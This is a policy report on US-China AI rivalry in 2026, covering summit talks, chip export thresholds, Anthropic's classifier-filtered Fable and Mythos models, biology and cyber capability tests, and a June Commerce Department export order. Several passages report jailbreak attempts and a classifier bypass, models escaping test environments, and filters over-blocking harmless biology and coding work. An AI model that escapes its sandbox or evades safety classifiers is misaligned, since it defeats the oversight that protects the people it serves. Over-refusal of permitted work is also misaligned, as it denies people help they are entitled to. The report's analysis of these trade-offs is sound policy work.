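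Xiao (2026) makes the scholarly case for openness in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, an essay first published in April. Xiao argues that Washington has moved from worrying about ethics and algorithmic harm to treating AI as a strategic contest. The main example is distillation, a common technique of uncertain legal status. American companies have used it on one another, but American politicians and companies now describe it as a national security threat when Chinese companies use it. Tighter access also leaves developing countries with a poor choice between accepting a foreign supplier's rules and spending years building their own systems.

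An episode that June gives some support to this worry about dependence. According to The Business Times, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign entity, wherever it was based, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company switched both models off until it had settled the matter with the administration, so customers in friendly countries suddenly lost access.

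Xiao's central question is how to stop security narratives from becoming "tools of exclusion", and Xiao asks for a balance between security and openness. This leaves room for some justified restrictions, but the April essay doesn't say which capabilities should be closed off, so a reader can't use it to judge any particular restriction.

Xiao's September essay is more concrete. It proposes that the two governments start with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. They could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, or draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also work on testing before release, incident reporting and emergency contact points. Xiao criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development itself as a threat, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda,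 which has let the Americans set most of it. Xiao also suggests that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. That is a modest request, though it would let China delay restrictions by scheduling talks.

State media and commentators tend to leave less room for compromise. In their introduction to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, Guancha.cn's editors describe one long campaign against Chinese high technology, beginning with the first Trump administration's blacklisting of the telecommunications company Huawei. They count Sullivan's "small yard, high fence" as a stage in that campaign. The formula was meant to persuade China that the controls were narrow, but on this evidence it did not.

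American officials have made the Chinese argument easier to believe. A White House spokesperson told Bloomberg that the administration wanted to "widen the gap between America and the rest of the world". Bessent said in September that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter", according to TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*. Both statements are about winning a competition, and Yuyuan Tantian's first condition is that Washington keep that aim separate from safety.

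Chinese officials also mix security concerns with objections to restricted access to AI. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as sources of new cybersecurity risks. His list of dangers also includes a "development gap", which TechRadar describes as a few major players cutting up the global supply chain and building closed-source monopolies. State-run Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, gave a similar list at a press conference. Wang warned about models that had broken out of their test environments and reached real systems, and also listed other countries' export controls as a risk.

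Wang also accused unnamed countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit foreign models. This helps explain why the Yuyuan Tantian writers insist on joint testing. American government tests found DeepSeek's model far more likely than American models to comply with malicious requests. If Chinese officials regard such results as propaganda, no test the US government runs alone will persuade them that a Chinese model is dangerous.

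Some Chinese developers reject the line. In a blog post that spread widely in September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu argued that everyone should get the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found that comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. Liu's position conflicts with both Beijing's and Washington's, because if the best models were released openly, the two governments would have nothing left to restrict jointly.

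### What China has asked for, and what it has passed up

In April 2026 a think-tank representative asked Anthropic in Singapore for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused, according to a New York Times report of 12 May, *China Sought Access to Anthropic's Newest A.I. The Answer Was No*. The headline attributes the request to China, but the think tank may have been acting on its own rather than for the government, so this one request is weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

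Bloomberg's August report is closer to the government, although it relies on unnamed sources. They said Chinese officials feared that an attacker could use Mythos against China, and that the officials questioned why Anthropic denied China the model "for normal purposes". These concerns are connected, because a country without Mythos may have to face attackers who have it. By referring to "normal purposes", the officials also assume that someone can separate them from dangerous ones, and the American two-part offer rests on the same assumption.

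Anthropic could give China access to the model by running it on its own computers and monitoring its use for safety, but Chinese commentators describe such monitoring as spying. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国* reports that Yuyuan Tantian claimed in a 19 September post that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it share information with American intelligence agencies without legal process when it thought this necessary. Wu Xinbo, an American studies scholar at Fudan, told Bloomberg that China worries about US AI companies passing customer data to their government or military. Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's vulnerability database reported the alleged backdoor.

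Running the model inside China would remove the risk of surveillance, but Anthropic would have to hand over the weights. The Chinese government would therefore find it hard to accept served access for anything sensitive, even though that is the layer a cautious leader would find easiest to offer. Served access might suit a school or a small business better.

China has also been slow to buy the chips it is allowed to buy. Reuters reports that in November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for H200s and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. That explanation suits him as an American official, because it suggests that the licences did little harm. The sellers had applied to export about four times as many chips as Washington had approved by May, so they expected customers. The shortage of orders probably reflects Chinese policy or the terms of sale more than whether Chinese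 companies could use the chips.

If Beijing is discouraging purchases of even H200s because it doesn't want to rely on an American supplier, it is unlikely to give up its own AI programme in exchange for services that Washington could withdraw overnight. H200s, unlike a subscription, keep working after the seller cuts off supply. Trump said after the November summit that he would accept selling China no chips at all, but noted that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

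China's responses to American restrictions have mostly been verbal. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that confrontation would disrupt its governance. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown only wished to slow the people catching up with them. The commerce ministry called American accusations about distillation groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reports. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that officials were drawing up possible sanctions on American AI companies but had no immediate plans to act. Sanctions would have little effect on Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China. Beijing has stronger options outside AI. In June it placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after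 the Pentagon added Alibaba and other Chinese firms to a list of companies it says support the Chinese military.

Beijing may also restrict its own exports. Jamison was responding to reports in July that the government was considering tighter limits on its best models. The clearest public sign came the next month, when the social media account Yuyuan Tantian proposed that developers release future models in tiers, with access depending on each model's power and risks. Bloomberg also reports that officials have talked with Alibaba and other companies about reducing the dangers of their increasingly powerful models. The tier proposal is far from being a rule, but if adopted, it would commit China to a dividing line of its own.

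An export limit, though, keeps even harmless models from foreigners and protects China's competitive position, whereas tiered release restricts dangerous models for Chinese users too. Either policy would deny some models to the third countries that China is courting with open models, and Beijing alone would decide which ones.

### What the summits agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, the first official one since May 2024. Scholars had kept talking in the meantime. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Chinese report on AI in both countries, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019 between the Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. A month after the Beijing summit, the state-run People's Daily Online complained in *AI for good*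 (2026) that some American politicians and companies were erecting barriers to cooperation.

The September meeting in Washington produced an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Less than a month earlier, the Yuyuan Tantian post had ruled out substantive talks until the United States proved that its rules bound its own companies. Either Beijing doesn't regard a channel for discussing risks as substantive talks, or the post stated an opening position.

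The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November don't quite match. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, KJZZ reports. Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge.

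None of these accounts mentions either leader proposing to share AI's benefits, such as access to models, a share of profits or AI-derived medicines. The two governments agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of trade, but it covers non-strategic goods such as farm products and consumer items. The Chinese readout of the November meeting left out chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a news analysis, even though a new American rule on chips took effect that day. The leaders may have said more in private. Bloomberg's sources had described China as seeking a "win-win" approach to the AI talks, which could include access. In public, however, the leaders treated AI as a danger and trade as a separate matter, so there was no obvious place to bargain over the two together. Their next chance to do so is the G20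 summit in Miami in December.

### Accepting the principle, or using it against every restriction

One reading of this record is that Beijing accepts that some AI capabilities need restricting but disputes who should decide. The joint-testing condition, the proposal for tiered release and Xi's remarks on human control all fit this reading. Chen's warning about Mythos fits too, because a minister who calls a model a cyber risk would find it hard to oppose all limits on such models.

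On the other reading, Chinese officials invoke the distinction between security and competition whenever Washington restricts something, but would never count an actual restriction as a security matter. Some evidence supports this reading too. The foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November chip rule. The commerce ministry rejected the distillation charges, and Wang classed export controls themselves as a danger. Kuo Yu-jen, a scholar at a Taiwanese university, thinks Xi's aim at the summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

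Protests against chip controls can't show which reading is right, because we would expect them under either one. Chips are useful for almost everything, so even an official who sincerely accepted Yuyuan Tantian's first condition could see the controls as competition. It would be strong evidence for the first reading if Chinese officials accepted a disadvantage to China by adopting tiered release, applying it to Chinese users and keeping a named capability out of open-weight models. An export ban alone would not be strong evidence, since a government interested only in competition might impose one too. It would also help to know whether DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would accept the outside audits demanded of American companies in the post.

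China's conduct in the new safety channel would be another test. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute has asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute. If Chinese negotiators refused to share incident reports unless the chip controls were lifted, that would support the second reading. In November, when China could have taken such a stand publicly, its ministries objected to the chip rule, but Xi still called for coordination on AI risks. This slightly favours the first reading, though the government may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel while it builds its own chips.

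For now, the first reading better fits Chinese statements about hacking and runaway AI agents, while the second fits nearly everything Chinese officials have said about compute. Both readings could be true, because Beijing can accept a narrow line around dangerous model capabilities and refuse any line that includes chips. Washington relies on chip controls because it doesn't expect to be able to check what Chinese developers do with the chips.

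Even if both sides sincerely agreed on the principle, they might not agree on where to draw the line. The first risk on Chen's list is ideological, including hostile forces using AI to spread false news and stir up discontent. American negotiators could hardly agree to include political speech among the capabilities both countries restrict. Amodei says his coalition should oppose AI-powered repression, and the Chinese government is unlikely to agree to restrict its own methods of rule.

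## Can dangerous capability be separated from useful capability?

Beijing and Washington both seem to assume that normal uses of AI can be separated from dangerous ones. If they can't, it hardly matters who draws the line. Engineers and officials have tried to separate the two through chips, models, training data and the filters between a model and its users, with very different results.

### Chips: a limit on quantity

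Frontier models are neural networks, and training or running one consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers. The same chip can run a model that reads chest X-rays or, with different weights loaded, one that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Both use the same arithmetic, so a manufacturer can't make the chip fast for medical use and slow for military use.

Export rules therefore measure speed. Since October 2023, BIS has scored chips by "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the chip's area, so that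 the rules also cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

These numbers measure how much computing a buyer gets, not what it is for. They also miss some of what makes a chip useful. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of about 2,400, roughly 15 per cent of the H100's. But the H20's memory is faster, supplying the processor with about 4 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.4. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was good for running models, though poor for training them. The US government began to require a licence for it in April 2025 and agreed to let sales resume that summer. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for the H200 caps both processing performance and memory speed.

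If only training were dangerous, a leader could sell chips suited to running models and withhold those needed to train them. This idea had some support when the Carnegie Endowment surveyed the debate in 2024, since running models may need fewer top chips than a frontier training centre does. It looks weaker now, because a model that spends more computing on a question often gives a better answer. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model has effort settings from low to maximum. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the low and medium settings already match or beat the previous model, while the higher ones cost more and perform much better.

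Running a model many times can also produce something dangerous that one run would probably miss. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Someone with the same model and ten times the chips can search ten times as much software.

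The later stages of training now also involve running the model many times. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Chips sold for serving models to users can do much of this work.

An AI leader can limit dangerous uses by limiting how many chips others get. A clinic with a few dozen chips can run an assistant but can't train a frontier model or search every operating system for vulnerabilities, which is why the Biden administration's diffusion rule used caps. But caps become a problem when a useful service grows. A tutor for a hundred million pupils needs a very large cluster, and on paper that cluster looks the same as one that could serve an army.

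### A skill that nobody set out to teach

Dangerous and useful capabilities may be hard to separate in a model, as in a chip, even though its developer chooses what to train it on. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic say the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They say the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software.

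Anthropic used an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to find faults in version 147 of the Firefox browser. When asked to turn those faults into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. For a short while, then, a leader could have offered a model that was good at fixing software and nearly useless for attacking it. But that was possible only because Opus 4.6 was bad at writing attacks, a weakness Mythos Preview didn't share.

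Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have to trust Anthropic's claim about intent. Training a model heavily on code also teaches it skills used in hacking. Whether or not a company intends that, there is no separate hacking training it could leave out without making the model a worse programmer.

The testing procedure shows how closely the two skills overlap. The model reads a program, guesses where a fault might be, runs the program to check, and writes a report with a demonstration that triggers the fault. Software maintainers and attackers both want the demonstration because it shows that the bug is real. Users also need less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious vulnerability in the evening and had a complete working exploit by morning.

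Defenders may still come out ahead. Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but they became a standard defensive tool. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, likewise calls AI cyber skills dual-use and expects they could strengthen defence, The Decoder reports. A Mozilla engineer who has used successive Claude models on Firefox all year says each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Carlini and colleagues add that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if companies release such models carelessly. That is an argument for giving defenders access first, which controls who has the capability and when,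 but does not separate the dangerous capability from the useful one.

### One model, two sets of filters

In June 2026 Anthropic tried another way of dividing a model, with Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but differ in their safeguard classifiers, which are smaller, separate AI programs that monitor the conversation. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. OpenAI divides GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in a similar way and reserves its strongest cyber functions for selected testers.

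According to Anthropic, the filters stop most of what they should. In tests that did not try to bypass them, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. The model also complied with none of an outside partner's single-turn harmful requests. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a public bounty produced no "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. AISI, however, made progress towards one in a brief test. Amazon researchers then reported a narrower bypass, which prompted the government order that took both models offline in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a retrained classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

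The company also found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. At least in that case, the restricted capability was already available elsewhere.

But the classifiers also hinder ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to slip through. It said at launch that the filters triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the share depends heavily on who is asking. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8 per cent of its test tasks. The classifier that fixed the Amazon bypass flagged more routine coding and debugging work than the one it replaced.

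Anthropic has since moved the line between permitted and blocked cybersecurity requests. According to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of an earlier system card, the company grades requests by how often they have innocent uses and puts vulnerability detection in a milder class than exploit development. From September, Fable 5.1 could look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, and Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cyber filters. Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by about another 60 per cent in November, Help Net Security reports. Together, the two reductions would leave roughly a sixth of the original blocks, though they may not compound because they come from different samples. Anthropic says the newer filters are as robust as the old ones, but this is its own assessment.

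Falling back to a weaker model works only if a suitably weak one is available. In a test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, and Opus 5.5, a generally available model, rediscovered 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. Anthropic still sends blocked cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, presumably because Opus 5.5 is too capable. Security analysts outside the vetted programmes therefore keep getting the same level of help while attackers' tools improve.

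Filters can also fail because they are switched off, and measures of their accuracy don't cover traffic that never passes through them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biological classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

Fable 5's most awkward limit was a fourth classifier, which covered work on building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that spread training across many machines. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. At launch, unlike the other filters, it gave users no notice when it was triggered. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the restrictions as a way to keep Chinese laboratories out, and reports that the loudest complaints came from Western AI researchers, who said the company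 was secretly downgrading them.

Within days Anthropic made the limit visible and apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), warning that users might see more false alarms as the company refined its filters. According to the system card, Anthropic did not want to speed up any developer, Chinese or not, that might lack comparable safeguards. A filter based on the content of requests can't easily distinguish a Chinese laboratory from a Californian one, because both are doing the same engineering.

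Such limits also reinforce the Chinese suspicion that safety rules disguise commercial rivalry. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a Chinese commentary that compares the restricted release of Mythos Preview to collecting protection money. Most Chinese technology coverage was more respectful.

### Biology: two thresholds

Models' cyber skill grew out of programming, and their biological skill also comes from ordinary material, including scientific papers, books and online discussion. Anthropic notes that models absorb virology and genetic engineering "alongside everything else". Developers have to decide how much of this knowledge is too much.

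Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use an existing type of weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type with the same potential.

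CB-1 is largely about access to known information on a limited set of known agents, so a narrow filter can target it. Anthropic used such a filter for some time. CB-2 is about research ability, which can't be reduced to a list of forbidden subjects, so a filter against it has to block all research or a large part of it.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called that judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a crop-protection exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three were plant pathologists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that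 comparable plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Six teams are a very small sample, but the exercise is informative because Anthropic's best indicator of danger was a task that any agriculture ministry would welcome. If the ability to plan a crop defence were separate from the ability to plan an attack, the exercise would have been poor evidence of the second.

A gene therapy test also involved a capability with both helpful and harmful uses. Harmless viruses called AAVs can carry corrective genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked its models to predict which altered versions of the virus's outer shell would assemble correctly, using unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein software by reasoning alone. Anthropic described this as promising for gene therapy but, if misused, a step towards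 designing dangerous viruses.

Other results counted against CB-2. Experts found that Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but seldom had new ideas. It also pursued plans after noticing flaws in them. In a trial, five teams used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan proved to have critical gaps. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The verdict is therefore a judgement about mixed evidence, and the blogger thezvi complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed it. He agrees with the company that Mythos 5.2, the November model, is still below CB-2. Anthropic also updated the threshold for novel weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

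At launch, Fable 5 diverted almost all biology queries to the weaker model. The developer seconds0 tried 120 harmless exam questions on it in June and reports that the filter blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test is tiny and unreviewed, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own account of the launch. An August update reduced biology-related diversions by about 85 per cent, mostly for health questions, clinical work and teaching, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

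The update left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its examples show how useful research can overlap with dangerous research. Producers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. In November Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, but most research tasks were still off limits. The filter has become good at letting students and doctors through, but drug discovery, which is among the largest benefits a leader could promise, remains blocked.

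### An illustration: ten harmful queries in a million

Suppose users send a million biology queries, ten of them harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but a filter this accurate would be fairly good. It would block nine or ten harmful queries and about 10,000 legitimate ones, which is roughly 1,000 legitimate queries for each harmful one.

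Even a small error rate, applied to nearly a million harmless queries, produces false alarms that far outnumber the ten harmful ones. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the catch rate at 95 per cent.

| Harmful queries per million | Harmless queries wrongly blocked | Harmful queries stopped | Legitimate queries stopped | Legitimate queries stopped per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
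| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 1,050 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | about 1,000 | about 105 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | about 9,990 | about 10.5 |

Whether 10,000 blocked queries are too many depends on how the provider handles them. If a weaker model answers them, most users lose little, but if the provider closes users' accounts or reports them, the harm is far greater. As the exam questions showed, the filter also affects biologists daily while mathematicians hardly notice it.

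Better engineering can move the filter from the first row to the second. But the illustration assumes that each query is either harmful or legitimate, and engineering can't make that true. A vaccine researcher's request about growing a virus may be word for word the same as one from someone who intends harm. Anthropic treats these two problems separately. It describes the almost certainly harmless requests it blocks as a safety margin, which the August update shrank, and dual-use requests as a different category that it blocks on purpose.

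Programmes for vetted users address the second problem by considering who is asking. Anthropic runs one for security teams and one for life scientists. Members get Mythos with looser safeguards in their own field and the usual ones elsewhere. Knowing that a query comes from a vaccine laboratory makes an innocent purpose much more likely, so the provider can justify answering it. But credentials don't rule out dangerous use. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. And when Mythos 5.1 launched that month, only American organisations could use it, so the programmes were not yet sharing its benefits abroad.

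### Leaving the knowledge out

All these filters sit outside the model, so they offer no protection once someone else has the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

A leader that wants to share weights must therefore remove the dangerous capability from the model itself. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 6.9 billion weights on data without biological material relevant to weapons. The models resisted attempts to teach them that material through as many as 10,000 steps of further training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This is the best evidence that an open-weight model can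 be safe in one respect and useful in others. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Filtering is also most likely to weaken abilities related to the removed material, which drug designers care about.

The method probably suits CB-1 better than CB-2. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was given RNA sequences with measured scores but no explanation of what the sequences did. It had to find the pattern, predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. Its predictions were better than those of 90 per cent of 57 skilled human participants. The task mostly requires data analysis and machine learning, so removing virology papers from the training data might not change the result much. In cybersecurity there is even less to remove, if Carlini and colleagues are right that the skill came from programming and reasoning.

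Another approach is to share narrow scientific models. A program that predicts how a protein folds can't write a phishing email or hack a bank, so a leader could share its weights with far less worry. Some developers also deliberately leave gaps in a model's training data. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, was not given the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, so it does badly on them.

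Restricting an AI system to one field removes dangers unrelated to that field but may leave the related ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that software built to steer chemists away from toxic molecules could also be used to find them. The software proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Nobody made the molecules, so the result doesn't show whether a user could.

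Narrow tools also become more powerful when a general model operates them. Mythos 5.1 used open-source design and folding programs to design proteins that bind to disease targets, and outside laboratories confirmed that nearly half its designs worked across 12 targets. Anthropic says the typical success rate is 10 to 15 per cent. When a leader shares a harmless folding program, its usefulness therefore depends on which assistant the recipient pairs it with.

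### From the drug to the assistant

Sharing finished medicines mostly avoids the problem of separating useful capability from dangerous capability. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. A leader could run such a model on its own computers, test the candidates, manufacture the one that works and ship it to the rival's hospitals, all without sharing the model. Separation is harder if the rival wants to make the drug itself, because equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Exporting countries have controlled sales of large fermenters for decades.

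Repaired software comes close to a medicine in this respect. When Mozilla fixes a Firefox bug that Mythos found, the fix protects users in Beijing and Boston equally, and none of them need access to the model. Attackers can learn from the fix where the hole was, however, which endangers anyone slow to update. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which offers more than a finished repair but less than direct access to the model. It uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest patches, and business customers can use it without joining the vetted programme. This separates the benefit from the danger fairly well as long as the code belongs to the customer, because an attacker could exploit a list of unrepaired holes in someone else's software.

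A general assistant has no such boundary, because its value lies in answering whatever people ask. The cancer drug, the tutor and the coding assistant from the beginning of the report can therefore be shared to different degrees. The drug can be shared in full. The tutor can teach mathematics without trouble, but its virology lessons will be interrupted. The coding assistant can find a vulnerability in a hospital's software but is blocked from showing how an intruder would exploit it, and that restriction holds only while the owner keeps the weights. To discover the next drug themselves, the rival's scientists need the capabilities that Anthropic still withholds from most of its own customers.

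## Can access be limited by who the user is?

A vaccine laboratory and a weapons maker may send a general assistant the same request. A leader that can't separate the useful capabilities from the dangerous ones can try to restrict who gets access, serving the laboratory but not the weapons maker, or allies but not the rival. The US government tried this twice in 2026, with two of Anthropic's models in June and with rented chips in November. American developers have been trying it for longer, by turning away Chinese companies and trying to detect customers who want a model's answers only to train another model.

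### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received an order from the Commerce Department, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person", wherever they were (wording reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026).

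Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export regulations treat people as foreign if they are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and companies as foreign if they are incorporated outside the US. Lutnick's order made no exception for allies. It covered a bank in London, a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom had helped build the models.

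Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider may know a customer's payment card and network address, but neither reveals citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, notes that businesses also build models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, which send requests automatically. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every employee behind its customers' programs.

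Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the department's export bureau, uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

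The department was also treating an answer from a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A "deemed export" to a foreigner inside the United States occurs only if someone releases controlled technology to that person. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Fable's users see neither its weights nor its source code, so Anthropic releases nothing to them.

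The department would most likely reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay counters that the regulations already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority plausible and the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

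If every answer an AI model gives a foreigner counts as an export, one official can cut off any country's access to hosted models by sending a letter. Otherwise, the US government must either let companies screen users themselves or ask Congress for new powers.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list, which he reserved the right to change at any time. The exemption covered foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

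The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the filtered one. Officials could vet a short list of organisations, but not the general public. The letter also made access depend on a person's employer instead of their citizenship. A British engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, while a hospital in Britain could not use even Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also retrained the filter that Amazon's researchers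 had bypassed, and promised officials earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

None of these terms required Anthropic to find out who its users were. The US government accepted better filters and closer cooperation instead of a nationality test that the company could not apply. For Mythos 5, however, Anthropic was still negotiating to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

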